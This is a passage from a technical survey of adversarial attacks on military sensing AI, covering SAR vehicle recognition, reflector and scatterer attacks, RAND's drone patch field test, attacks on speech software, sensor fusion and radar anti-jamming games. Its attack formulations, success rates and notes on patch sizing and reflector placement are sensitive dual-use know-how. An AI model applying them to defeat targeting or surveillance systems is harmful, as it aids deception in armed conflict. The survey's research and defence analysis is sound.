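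E(f, φ) = Σᵢ Aᵢ · exp[−j(4πf/c)(xᵢ cos φ + yᵢ sin φ)]

where Aᵢ is the strength of scatterer i, xᵢ and yᵢ give its position, and j is the square root of −1. The expression in round brackets is the scatterer's distance along the line of sight, which the exponential turns into a phase. An inverse Fourier transform then recovers the positions. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, use a fuller model with four more numbers per scatterer, for its length, its orientation and how its echo varies with frequency and angle.

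Only the side of the vehicle that faces the radar reflects strongly, and the far side lies in a radar shadow. As the radar moves around the vehicle, some corners go out of view and others come into view. Images of the same tank from the front and from the side may have few bright points in common.

### What a score of 99% measures

DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released the MSTAR radar images in the late 1990s. The images show ten types of ground vehicle, including tanks, personnel carriers, a rocket launcher and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar pointed down at 17 degrees, then classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Networks now classify about 99% of these correctly.

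The test is easier than it sounds because, in the version that Peng and colleagues use, each type has only one vehicle, which appears in both the training and the test images. In *SAIPAS* (2025, revised 2026), Lemeire, Law and colleagues point out that all the images of a type show the same physical scene. A network could therefore do well by recognising the ground under the vehicle. Some studies, such as *SRAW-Attack* (2026), make the test easier still by dividing the images at random, which can put nearly identical views of a vehicle in both sets.

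*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much the surrounding ground helps networks recognize a vehicle. One set of networks was trained and tested on images with the vehicle blanked out, and another on images with everything blanked out except a square around the vehicle. On MSTAR, networks given only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide reached 73.3% accuracy.

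| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Researchers have warned about the backgrounds in MSTAR images since 2004. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) concluded that the problem normally stays hidden because the training and test images have such similar backgrounds.

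*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a much larger set, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. It reports 194,324 images, but according to Shaya this includes each image twice, in two coordinate systems. When a network trained on two simple scenes was tested on vehicles in a factory, a city and woodland, its accuracy fell to 22.8%. Removing the background raised it to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. Most of the loss remained, perhaps because the remaining square still included some ground around the vehicle. Other networks have scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on the same test.

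Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle blanked out. The network in the table, which was pretrained on photographs, scored about six points lower. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8%.

A change in the radar's height has a similar effect. With the amount of training data fixed, average accuracy was between 71% and 89% at the training angles. It fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. The US Air Force program that was right only about a quarter of the time was also given a steeper view than the one in its training data.

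Real libraries cover some vehicles more fully than others. An air force might have images of its own vehicles from every height but images of an enemy's newest launcher from only one. Shaya reproduced this situation and found that adding data on some vehicles can make others harder to recognise. With a 45-degree gap between training and test angles, the network recognised the types that lacked images from the test angle 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images. It mistook most images of these types for types it had seen from that angle.

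These weaknesses also make attacks on MSTAR networks hard to interpret. A reflector on a tank leaves the surrounding ground unchanged, so a network that relies on the ground might resist the attack better than one that relies on the tank itself.

### From pixels to reflectors

The first attacks on radar recognition came from research on photographs and changed the image pixel by pixel. An opponent could do this only by breaking into the radar's computer. Many of these perturbations are also fragile. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled eight networks 99.8% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time after a slight blur. An attack that altered the grainy texture of the radar image was almost as effective after the same blur, so defenders cannot count on perturbations being fragile.

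Their own attack adds imaginary scatterers instead. It computes the image I(Θ) that a few extra scatterers with parameters Θ would produce, adds it to the vehicle's image x, and searches for the parameters that most increase the network's loss:

maximise over Θ: J(x + I(Θ), y)

An attack with three scatterers adjusts 21 parameters, whereas a pixel attack can adjust thousands. The attacker knows the network and has the exact image the radar will take. On 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight networks had classified correctly, one scatterer caused an error 53.7% of the time, two 77.1% and three 87.2%. When the attacker computed three scatterers on one network and used them against another, the average error rate fell to 25.7%.

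Some of the scattering model's solutions are physically unrealistic, because the search could put a scatterer in the vehicle's radar shadow, where a real reflector would receive almost no signal to return. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) therefore confined the scatterers to the vehicle, where they could also travel with it. The group, from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, again assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the network and that the viewing direction was fixed. In simulations on 100 images and nine classifiers, its attack was much more successful than the 2022 attack after the group discarded scatterers that lay off the vehicle.

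*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) later used the on-vehicle attack to test a defence. In this test, also simulated, the attack cut the undefended classifier's accuracy from 90.0% to 59.2% with one scatterer, 33.5% with two and 30.5% with three. *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024) calls examples of this kind "pseudo physics" because they leave out the actual imaging process and so cannot be carried over to a three-dimensional scene.

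### Attacks prepared on simulated images

An army is unlikely to have its enemy's target-recognition network or the radar images used to train it. But it can simulate radar images of its own tanks in detail, and it may be able to work out the enemy radar's frequency, resolution and viewing geometry from intelligence and intercepted signals. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker in this position in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*. Several of them, at China's National University of Defense Technology, had also worked on the 2022 attack.

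One study used a US Air Force data set that pairs 1,345 real images of ten vehicle types with simulated images from the same angles. Eleven victim networks were trained on the real images. The attacker trained a substitute network on the simulated images, computed a perturbation for each one and added it to the matching real image. These perturbations fooled the victims 25.0% of the time on average, compared with 51.9% when the attacker had real training data. The substitute trained on simulated images recognised only 66% of the real ones.

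The researchers then retrained the substitute so that noise in its input changed the direction of its gradients less. The idea is that a direction that is stable under noise is also more likely to carry over from simulation to reality. Together with changes to the network's design, this raised the success rate to 47.4%. Two other substitutes reached 46.1% and 52.7%. Random noise within the same limit fooled the victim models less than 0.2% of the time.

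Keeping radar images secret therefore protected these networks much less than the first result suggested. But the attacker still changed pixels directly, by up to 6% of the brightness range, and the paired images gave it the exact viewing angle. The networks had also trained on the images under attack, so their error rates on new images could differ.

### When the attacker does not know the angle

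A satellite's orbit shows roughly when and from where it will look. An aircraft may come from any direction. Lemeire and colleagues, whose work the US Air Force helped fund, looked for one arrangement of reflectors that would work from all sides. Each simulated reflector is a metal corner 30 centimetres across that returns a strong echo over a quarter-turn, so four can cover the full circle. Instead of raising the loss for one image, the search raises the average over N views:

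maximise over Θ: (1/N) Σₙ J(xₙ + Iₙ(Θ), y)

Here xₙ is the vehicle's image in view n, and Iₙ(Θ) is what the reflectors add to it. To calculate Iₙ, the simulation follows 15 paths by which a wave can bounce off a reflector's plates, then passes the echo through a model of the receiver and the image processor. This models the physics more completely than the 2022 study did.

The attacker knows the network and the radar's specifications. The main network attacked was AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, which was 99.6% accurate on MSTAR.

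| Attacker's knowledge of the angle | Reflectors | Images misclassified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | 1 | up to 99.2% |
| Within 45 degrees | 1 | 47.3% |
| None | 3 | 40.7% |
| None | 4 | 69.1% |
| None | 8 | 82.2% |
| None, positions chosen at random | 4 | 7.4% |

Four bright reflectors in random positions did little harm, so the attack must exploit something particular to the network. The arrangements computed for AConvNet also fooled another network, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, but those computed for other networks generally lost much of their effect when used against a different network.

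A second image taken from a well-separated direction could help the defender. If errors in the two images were independent, four reflectors would cause both to be misclassified about 48% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one label would be correct, and any disagreement between the two would warn the operator that something was wrong.

Several simplifications probably favour the attacker. The simulation leaves out waves that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, and cases where the hull hides a reflector. MSTAR's brightness scale is arbitrary, so the researchers had to assume how bright a reflector would look beside a tank. On a real vehicle, the chosen positions might obstruct a sensor or a moving part. The crew would also have to realign the reflectors after the vehicle moved against its background. Lemeire and colleagues know of no such attack that has been validated in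 flight.

### Training on modelled attacks

Peng and colleagues used their scatterers for adversarial training, the method that cost classifiers of radio signals so much accuracy on clean inputs. They trained one AConvNet on images with three adversarial scatterers and another on pixel perturbations from PGD:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on pixels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
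| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, perhaps because MSTAR is so easy that a network can tell the vehicles apart without some features. Training on three scatterers also helped against one or two, and against a more thorough search than the one used in training. But it made the network much more vulnerable to pixel perturbations. Training on pixel perturbations barely helped against scatterers.

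A defender who expects reflectors should therefore not rely on a score measured against pixel attacks. Such scores are still common. For example, *ARMOR* (2026), which combines adversarial training with hardware design to make radar recognition fast and robust, defines robustness as accuracy under PGD. Even the network trained on scatterers misidentified more than half of the vehicles with three scatterers, so its labels would need support from another source of evidence before anyone acted on them.

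### Defences based on the physics of radar

A network might be harder to fool if it learned how a target's echo depends on the target's shape and orientation. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) tested this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, using 715,000 simulated images of simple shapes such as cones and cylinders. One network had to estimate the target's orientation as well as its shape. Another learned to produce similar internal features for targets of similar shape, size and orientation. For adversarial training, they perturbed the received signal before forming the image, which is closer to what an opponent could do than altering the finished pixels.

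They then used DeepFool, an attack not used in training, to find the smallest perturbation that changed each label. The perturbation averaged 2.01% of the image's overall magnitude for the basic network, 2.09% when the network also estimated orientation, and 2.24% when adversarial training was combined with the similarity features. The last figure varied by about 0.26 points between runs, so the improvement may be partly chance. The similarity features improved ordinary accuracy more, raising it from 89.6% to 92.1%, while adversarial training alone lowered it to 87.1%.

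Brignac and colleagues obtained far larger gains by using viewing geometry during classification. Their defence feeds the received image to a generative model, which produces images of the same vehicle as it might appear to the radar from other angles. The classifier labels each image, and the defence outputs the most common label. The generative model has learned what real vehicles look like, so it tends to leave out features that do not fit.

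Using ten generated views raised accuracy from 90.0% to 94.7% on 500 clean MSTAR images, from 30.5% to 85.6% under the on-vehicle attack with three scatterers, and from zero to 94.2% under the strongest PGD attack. The method does not train on any of these attacks. Voting over copies with random noise, as in randomised smoothing, gave almost no protection against two or three scatterers, and stronger noise severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

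As with the denoiser for radio signals, the attacks appear to have targeted only the classifier, since accuracy under one pixel attack was 95.8%, slightly higher than with no attack. The 85.6% is therefore probably not the worst case. The generator was also trained on the same ten vehicle types as in the test. Given a type outside its training data, it might redraw the vehicle as one of those ten, and the vote would then be wrong with high confidence.

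### Trials outdoors

ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* reports that the Danish armed forces tested decoys and concealment against satellite radar in 2026. Some decoys were metal and built to imitate the radar echoes of real equipment. ICEYE, which operates radar satellites and has a commercial interest in the subject, reports that a decoy shaped like a tank can look like something else in a SAR image. This is consistent with the physics, because the bright points in the image depend more on corners and materials than on the visible outline. The company used the data to refine its own recognition models, so exposing decoys to a satellite may help train future classifiers.

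These were decoys, not perturbations computed against a network. Researchers have tested computed attacks on cameras outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes printed patterns on and around real vehicles, filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. Such printed patterns would have little effect on a radar echo. For radar, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) proposes a patch that causes missed detections and false alarms, but claims only the "potential for physical realization".

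## RAND's test of whether such attacks would work in the field

Most of the attacks on radio and radar classifiers described so far took place inside a computer. RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US military, studied whether an enemy could carry out such attacks in a war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic work implies. They argued that an enemy would struggle to design and deploy these attacks, and would often do better with cheaper methods such as ordinary camouflage.

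In RAND's scenario, a US force uses cameras, synthetic aperture radar and receivers that intercept communications to look for a valuable enemy asset. People can examine only a small share of the data, so AI systems search it, another program combines their detections, and people review only what the software reports. The enemy tries to keep the asset out of those reports.

The team assumed that the enemy would have to change something physical, such as the paint on a vehicle, because an intruder in the US network could do far worse than alter pixels. But the team also notes that an intruder could alter data subtly and keep its access, which is a good reason to choose altering pixels over open destruction. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, probably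 most, adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites RAND to support the view that academic attacks may fail in practice, and considers cyberattacks on AI systems often more practical for anyone with access. RAND's conclusion therefore applies only to enemies outside the network.

### How much the attacker needs to know

The first test used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. A small network classified 73% of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues attacked it with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues and varied what the attacker knew. An attacker who did not have the network had to train a substitute.

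| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|
| The network itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. An attacker who knew nothing did only ten percentage points worse than one who knew everything, which seems at odds with the team's view that these attacks require too much knowledge. The team suggests that CIFAR-10 images are so alike that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the original. When the team blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. Actual differences in data can matter more. In the tests on radar images, an attacker with simulated training images was at first only half as successful as one with real images.

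The team also tried two defences. One was to keep spare networks in reserve, in case the enemy stole the one in use. But splitting the training data among three networks made each weaker, and they scored 10 to 12% against the attacker who knew nothing, compared with 18% for a single network trained on all the data. The other was to scramble the pixels before classification in a way the enemy would find hard to copy. This made the attacks much less effective, but it destroyed local patterns the network relied on and reduced its ordinary accuracy by 20%.

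### A Jeep in the desert

For the outdoor test, the team used adversarial patches, which are printed patterns computed to mislead a model. A patch covers only part of the scene, but its colours can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes.

RAND researchers fixed patches about 1.2 metres square to a Jeep Wrangler, laid others along its route, and had a drone film it driving around a property in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They then ran three versions of a common detector, Faster R-CNN, on the video: one trained on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars and one on drone pictures of a Humvee. The attacker had full knowledge of all three detectors.

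Before going outdoors, the team added the patches to images by computer. Zhang and colleagues report that this cut detection rates to nearly zero, but the measure they used was mean average precision (mAP). A detector draws boxes around objects and ranks them by confidence. Average precision summarises how precise that list remains as one goes down it to find more of the real objects, and mAP averages the result over the classes of object. It falls when the detector misses objects, but also when false boxes outrank real ones. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, a paper on the same experiment, give recall as well. These are the figures for the larger patches, with mAP first and recall second:

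| Detector's training images | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humvee, from a drone | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |
| Cars, from aircraft | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Many objects, from satellites | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |

The Humvee detector still found the Humvee almost as often as before. Its mAP fell sharply because it also drew false boxes on and around the patch. A few dozen false boxes ranked above each real one would be enough to produce this score. The patch therefore worked well as a decoy but did little to hide the vehicle. RAND's study left out decoys and false positives, even though people in its scenario review every reported detection and would waste time on dozens of false ones. The patch did hide objects from the detector trained on aerial photographs of cars, but some of this effect came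 from covering part of the image, as the test with a random pattern shows. The satellite detector performed too poorly even without the patch for its scores to mean much.

The team's two accounts of the outdoor test differ. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches made detectors split the Jeep into two objects at about 100 feet, but stopped working at greater heights because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which the patches worked as intended, which would have meant making the detector draw false boxes or suppressing real ones. The accounts are compatible if splitting the Jeep in two does not count as success, and it shouldn't, since the software would still report a vehicle. The 100-foot limit therefore applies to a minor detection error, and neither account describes a frame in which the Jeep went undetected.

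### Why the patches failed

Part of the explanation is how the team made the patches. In the satellite images, one pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch of 160 by 160 pixels represented a square 48 metres across. The team printed it 1.2 metres across, 40 times smaller. In computer tests, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size was enough to cancel its effect. The team designed only one patch to work at different sizes, from half to double the original, and it did no better outdoors. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patches still produced false boxes, so printing had not ruined the patterns.

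Zhang and colleagues extrapolate from the desert to surveillance aircraft, and estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field. That would rule out patches on moving vehicles. But the number of pixels on the patch depends on the lens as well as the distance. An object of length L at a distance d spans

fL / d

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If a distant aircraft uses a lens long enough to make a vehicle recognisable, the lens enlarges a patch on its roof in the same proportion. When a vehicle 4.5 metres long spans 90 pixels, a patch of 1.2 metres spans 24, whatever the distance. Haze and slanting views would still favour the defender, but the football field is not a general requirement.

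The team used one attack method and detectors each trained for no more than eight hours on a graphics processor. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that a better-funded attacker might succeed, though they doubt it. The claim that ordinary camouflage would work better than a patch is plausible, but the team did not test it.

### Other tests from the air

An earlier field test went much better for the attacker. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars, then filmed them from a building at 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres (nearly 200 feet). Depending on the car, the light and the place, patches on or around the cars lowered the detector's average score for the presence of an object by 25% to 80%. A detector would still easily find a car whose score fell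 from 0.9 to 0.7, but would normally miss one whose score fell to 0.2.

Du and colleagues had an advantage over RAND's attacker because they computed their patches from hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights. They did not print any random patterns for comparison. In tests on a computer, random patches lowered scores by 22% to 51%, so part of the outdoor effect may come simply from covering the roof. RAND's patches had no effect above about 100 feet, but this experiment shows that a patch can work from nearly twice that height when the attacker knows the detector, the place and the viewpoint. An army defending a fixed site might know the place and the viewpoint.

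*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* takes its outdoor results from Du and colleagues, whom its table cites, so it is not a second field test. Its new results come from tests on a computer, in which an adversarial roof patch cut mAP from 56% to 6% and a random patch cut it to 20%. On a computer, strips laid on the ground around the car lowered scores more than roof patches did, but outdoors they lowered them less, perhaps because small placement errors spoil the pattern.

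A simulation from September 2026 supports RAND's view that patches weaken with distance. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put a two-metre decal on the roofs of simulated vehicles to attack a segmentation model, which labels each pixel of an image. They had full knowledge of the model. With the camera almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. The simulated camera had a fixed lens, so the decline reflects the decal shrinking in the image and may not apply to a camera that can zoom. Tilting the view also weakened the attack, which never succeeded beyond 60 degrees from the vertical.

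Against four object detectors, the computed pattern raised the failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over an ordinary decal of the same size, even for the detector that the attacker knew completely.

The same study helps explain why attacks that look highly effective in published images do so little on a vehicle. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate decal for each of 24 images, every attack succeeded. But a driver cannot change the decal for every frame, and a single printable decal for all vehicles and views succeeded on only 42% of the same images. Limiting the colours to those a particular printer could reproduce did not consistently weaken the attack, so printing was not the main obstacle.

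Shrestha and colleagues then printed decals for toy cars and photographed 24 pairs of scenes, with and without the decals. None of the attacks succeeded, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 13%. The simulation had predicted 12%, so the test was too small to show whether printing and photographing the decals changed the success rate.

Much of the recent work on vehicle camouflage is similarly far from field conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars for its "real-world" tests. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds patterns from a fixed palette, as military designers do, but does not claim that they hide anything outdoors. *VFACamou* (2026) argues that people easily notice existing adversarial patterns, and tries to deceive both drone cameras and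 human observers.

Infrared cameras require a different kind of patch because they record the heat a surface gives off, not its printed colours. The physical tests in *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) used a camera on a tripod and pedestrians wearing cold patches, a very different setting from an aircraft viewing a vehicle. *AdvDyn* (2026) explains that patches based on temperature lose their sharp edges and drift over time. It proposes panels that use a current or voltage to change how strongly they radiate without changing temperature.

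### One sighting every 3.3 seconds

RAND has another argument, which would hold even if patches worked. Suppose that a patch fools the detector in 99% of video frames. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the detector would still identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for a good program to track it. At 30 frames a second, the average time between correct frames is

1 / (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds.

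According to a note in their report, this assumes uncorrelated errors. The average does not depend on that assumption, but the chance of seeing the vehicle soon does. If errors are independent from frame to frame, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for t seconds is 0.99³⁰ᵗ, which is 37% after 3.3 seconds and 5% after ten.

However, consecutive frames are nearly identical. A car travelling at 10 metres a second moves 33 centimetres between frames, and the camera sees it from almost the same angle in the same light, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If each success or failure lasted a whole second, ten seconds of video would contain ten independent trials instead of 300, and the chance of staying hidden would rise from 5% to 90%.

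A single correct frame is also weak evidence because detectors make false detections. In the desert, the satellite-trained detector drew spurious boxes in the background. A tracker that guarded against these by ignoring anything it did not see in two successive frames would take an average of 10,100 frames, or 5.6 minutes, to register the vehicle, even if the failures were independent. RAND's argument is strongest when a drone circles a moving vehicle for a long time, since changes in angle and light make the failures less alike.

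### Reflectors and recorded voices

For radar, the team pasted MSTAR vehicles into larger scenes, so a detector had to find and identify each vehicle. The detector's mAP was 57%. Placing a simulated metal corner reflector about 30 centimetres wide at the centre of each vehicle cut this to 32%, but scattering reflectors at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its mAP to 56%. The team adds that a reflector attracts attention, because a bright spot suggests a man-made object and might prompt someone to send a camera.

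The reflectors always sat at the centre, so the retrained detector had only that arrangement to learn. The experiment therefore tested a crude trick more than a computed attack. Retraining undid much less of the damage in the radar simulations described earlier, where the attacker computed the positions.

For intercepted communications, the team tested software that identifies who is speaking, using Mandarin recordings of 100 people:

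| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---:|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed perturbation | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The "slow" attack, as the team calls it, lowers the sampling rate, which discards some of the recording's information. A reduction of just 10% did serious damage, though listeners could not hear the change. This is RAND's best evidence that an enemy has simpler options than a computed attack, although a defender could respond by converting every recording to the same low rate before analysing it.

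The comparison was unfair to the computed attack, though. The team used the Carlini-Wagner method to alter recordings so that they would fool a program that transcribes speech, then measured the side effect on a different program that identifies speakers. The attack succeeded every time against the transcription program. For example, the program transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although the altered recording sounded no different to people.

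The attack needed full knowledge of the transcription program, and it failed when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. But that link was so noisy that the software could not transcribe unaltered recordings properly either. Zhang and colleagues also describe a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that requires no inside knowledge and succeeded 70 to 100% of the time when played through a loudspeaker. Such tests usually take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone, but the team accepts that attacks on speech software may be approaching practical use. The team did not test the recognition of radar or other non-speech signals, partly to keep the work unclassified.

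### Combining sensors over time

RAND mainly recommends combining sensors. Printed patches don't deceive radar and reflectors don't disguise voices, so the enemy would have to mislead several systems at once. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues more broadly that good system design can often contain the danger without a robust model.

The simplest way to combine three sensors is a majority vote, but this can fail in RAND's scenario, which assumes only that at least one sensor detects the asset. If a vehicle carries an effective patch and keeps its radios off, the other two sensors miss it and outvote the radar. Accepting any single detection would catch that vehicle but cause more false alarms. If each sensor falsely reports 1% of empty places and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises false alarms at about 0.03% of empty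 places and the any-sensor rule at about 3%. An enemy with decoys could easily exploit the any-sensor rule.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate simultaneous failure with a car crash. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Two of these three kinds of sensor failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed.

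The car's software apparently relied on whichever sensor reported a detection instead of combining their data. It changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision and discarded her past positions each time, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and US accident investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

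RAND recommends a similar approach for military systems. The software should keep a list of objects, match each new detection to one of them whatever its current label, and let the evidence accumulate. One standard way to do this is Bayes' rule, which updates the odds that a target is present after each report:

new odds = old odds × P(report | target) / P(report | no target)

Suppose the odds of a target at some spot are 1 to 1,000, and a radar detects 90% of targets but also falsely reports one at 1% of empty spots. One radar detection multiplies the odds by 90, raising the probability of a target to 8%. A second detection from a new direction raises it to 89%. If a camera with the same error rates then reports nothing, the probability falls to 45%. A system that allows for deception might instead assume the camera would miss half of all targets, in which case the probability falls only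 to 80%. Such differences cannot be captured by a vote. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors are independent, the same assumption that weakened the argument about video frames.

The team also suggests running the detector on enlarged and reduced copies of each image, because a patch's effect depends heavily on its size. This would require few resources, but it should help less against patches designed to work at several sizes.

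Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor at a time. However, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) cites research on physical attacks against the combined cameras and lidar of driverless cars. Cameras and lidar both depend on light reflected from an object's surface, so one object might deceive both. A camera, a radar and a radio receiver have less in common, so RAND's combination of the three is harder to attack.

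Human review is the other safeguard. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in IEEE Spectrum that military opponents will have the time and ability to build these attacks, but that people can usually recognise them. He made an exception for surveillance, where there is too much data for people to check. RAND's scenario has this weakness, since people review only what the software reports and would never see a vehicle it missed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are hard to notice and recommend that people monitor the software for patterns of failure. Engineers can retrain the detector to recognise a patch once someone finds it, but people would have to check some of the footage in which the software reported nothing to find one.

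## Learned controllers for radar and jamming

A radar under jamming must choose what to transmit next, and the jammer can learn from each choice. Karen Zita Haigh, a specialist in AI for electronic warfare, reserves the term "cognitive" for systems that predict activity in the spectrum, choose actions to reach a goal and learn from the results, at the speed of the mission and with little supervision. In *FTCN Replay*, the trade magazine JED's account of an interview with her, she says that a system whose action failed should "do something else next time". This is difficult because the opponent can also learn and partly controls what the system learns from.

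### A thousand rounds a second

*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a contest of this kind. A 10-kilowatt radar sends 1,000 pulses a second towards a target 100 kilometres away that carries a 1-kilowatt jammer. Each pulse is divided into four subpulses. The radar can send each subpulse on any of three frequencies, so it has 3⁴ = 81 options per pulse. The jammer picks up the pulse and sends back noise on frequencies it chooses. Although the jammer is weaker, its noise can drown out the echo, because the noise travels only one way while the radar's energy spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back.

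The radar judges each subpulse by its signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio:

SINR = P_R / (P₀ + m·P_J)

P_R is the power of the echo at the radar's receiver, P₀ the power of the background noise there and P_J the power of the jamming. m is 1 if both sides chose the same frequency and 0 otherwise. The radar can also tell from the received signal which frequencies the jammer used. Each side therefore learns the other's choice after every pulse, which makes the contest a repeated game.

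In reinforcement learning, a controller finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. It follows a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training looks for the policy that achieves the following:

maximise over π: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward after pulse t, such as 1 for detecting the target and 0 for missing it. E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a detection 100 pulses from now counts 37% as much as one now.

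Many anti-jamming studies use a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates this long-run reward for each available action. A trained DQN controller normally takes the action with the highest estimate, so it responds the same way each time the same situation occurs.

### Why a predictable radar loses

Suppose that a radar can use frequency A or B, and that the target reflects A better. These are its chances of detecting the target with one pulse:

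| Radar's frequency | Jammer on A | Jammer on B |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 10% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 10% |

If the jammer stays on B, the radar soon learns to use A every time and detects the target with 90% of its pulses. A jammer that adapts to this will move to A and cut the figure to 10%. If the radar then moves to B, the jammer can follow. Alternating between A and B does not help for long, because the jammer can learn the pattern.

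Now let the radar choose at random, using A with probability p. Its chance of detection is

0.1p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.5p if the jammer is on A, and

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p if the jammer is on B.

The jammer will pick whichever option gives the lower detection rate, so the radar does best where the two rates are equal, at p = 0.5/1.3, or about 38%. It then detects the target 41% of the time whatever the jammer does, whereas choosing each frequency half the time would guarantee only 35%. Learning the value of p doesn't help the jammer, provided that it cannot predict individual pulses. The radar uses A, its better frequency, less often than B because the jammer's best mix covers A 62% of the time.

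These two mixes form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The radar's mix is safe, but it can't take advantage of a predictable jammer. Even if the jammer always uses B, the mix detects the target only 41% of the time, less than half as often as always using A would.

Choosing the radar's frequency at random also fails if the jammer can detect the pulse before it is set to a frequency. Modern jammers can identify a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds, according to Liu and colleagues, and a pulse lasts much longer than that, so radars have begun to change frequency within a pulse.

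### Learning against simulated jammers

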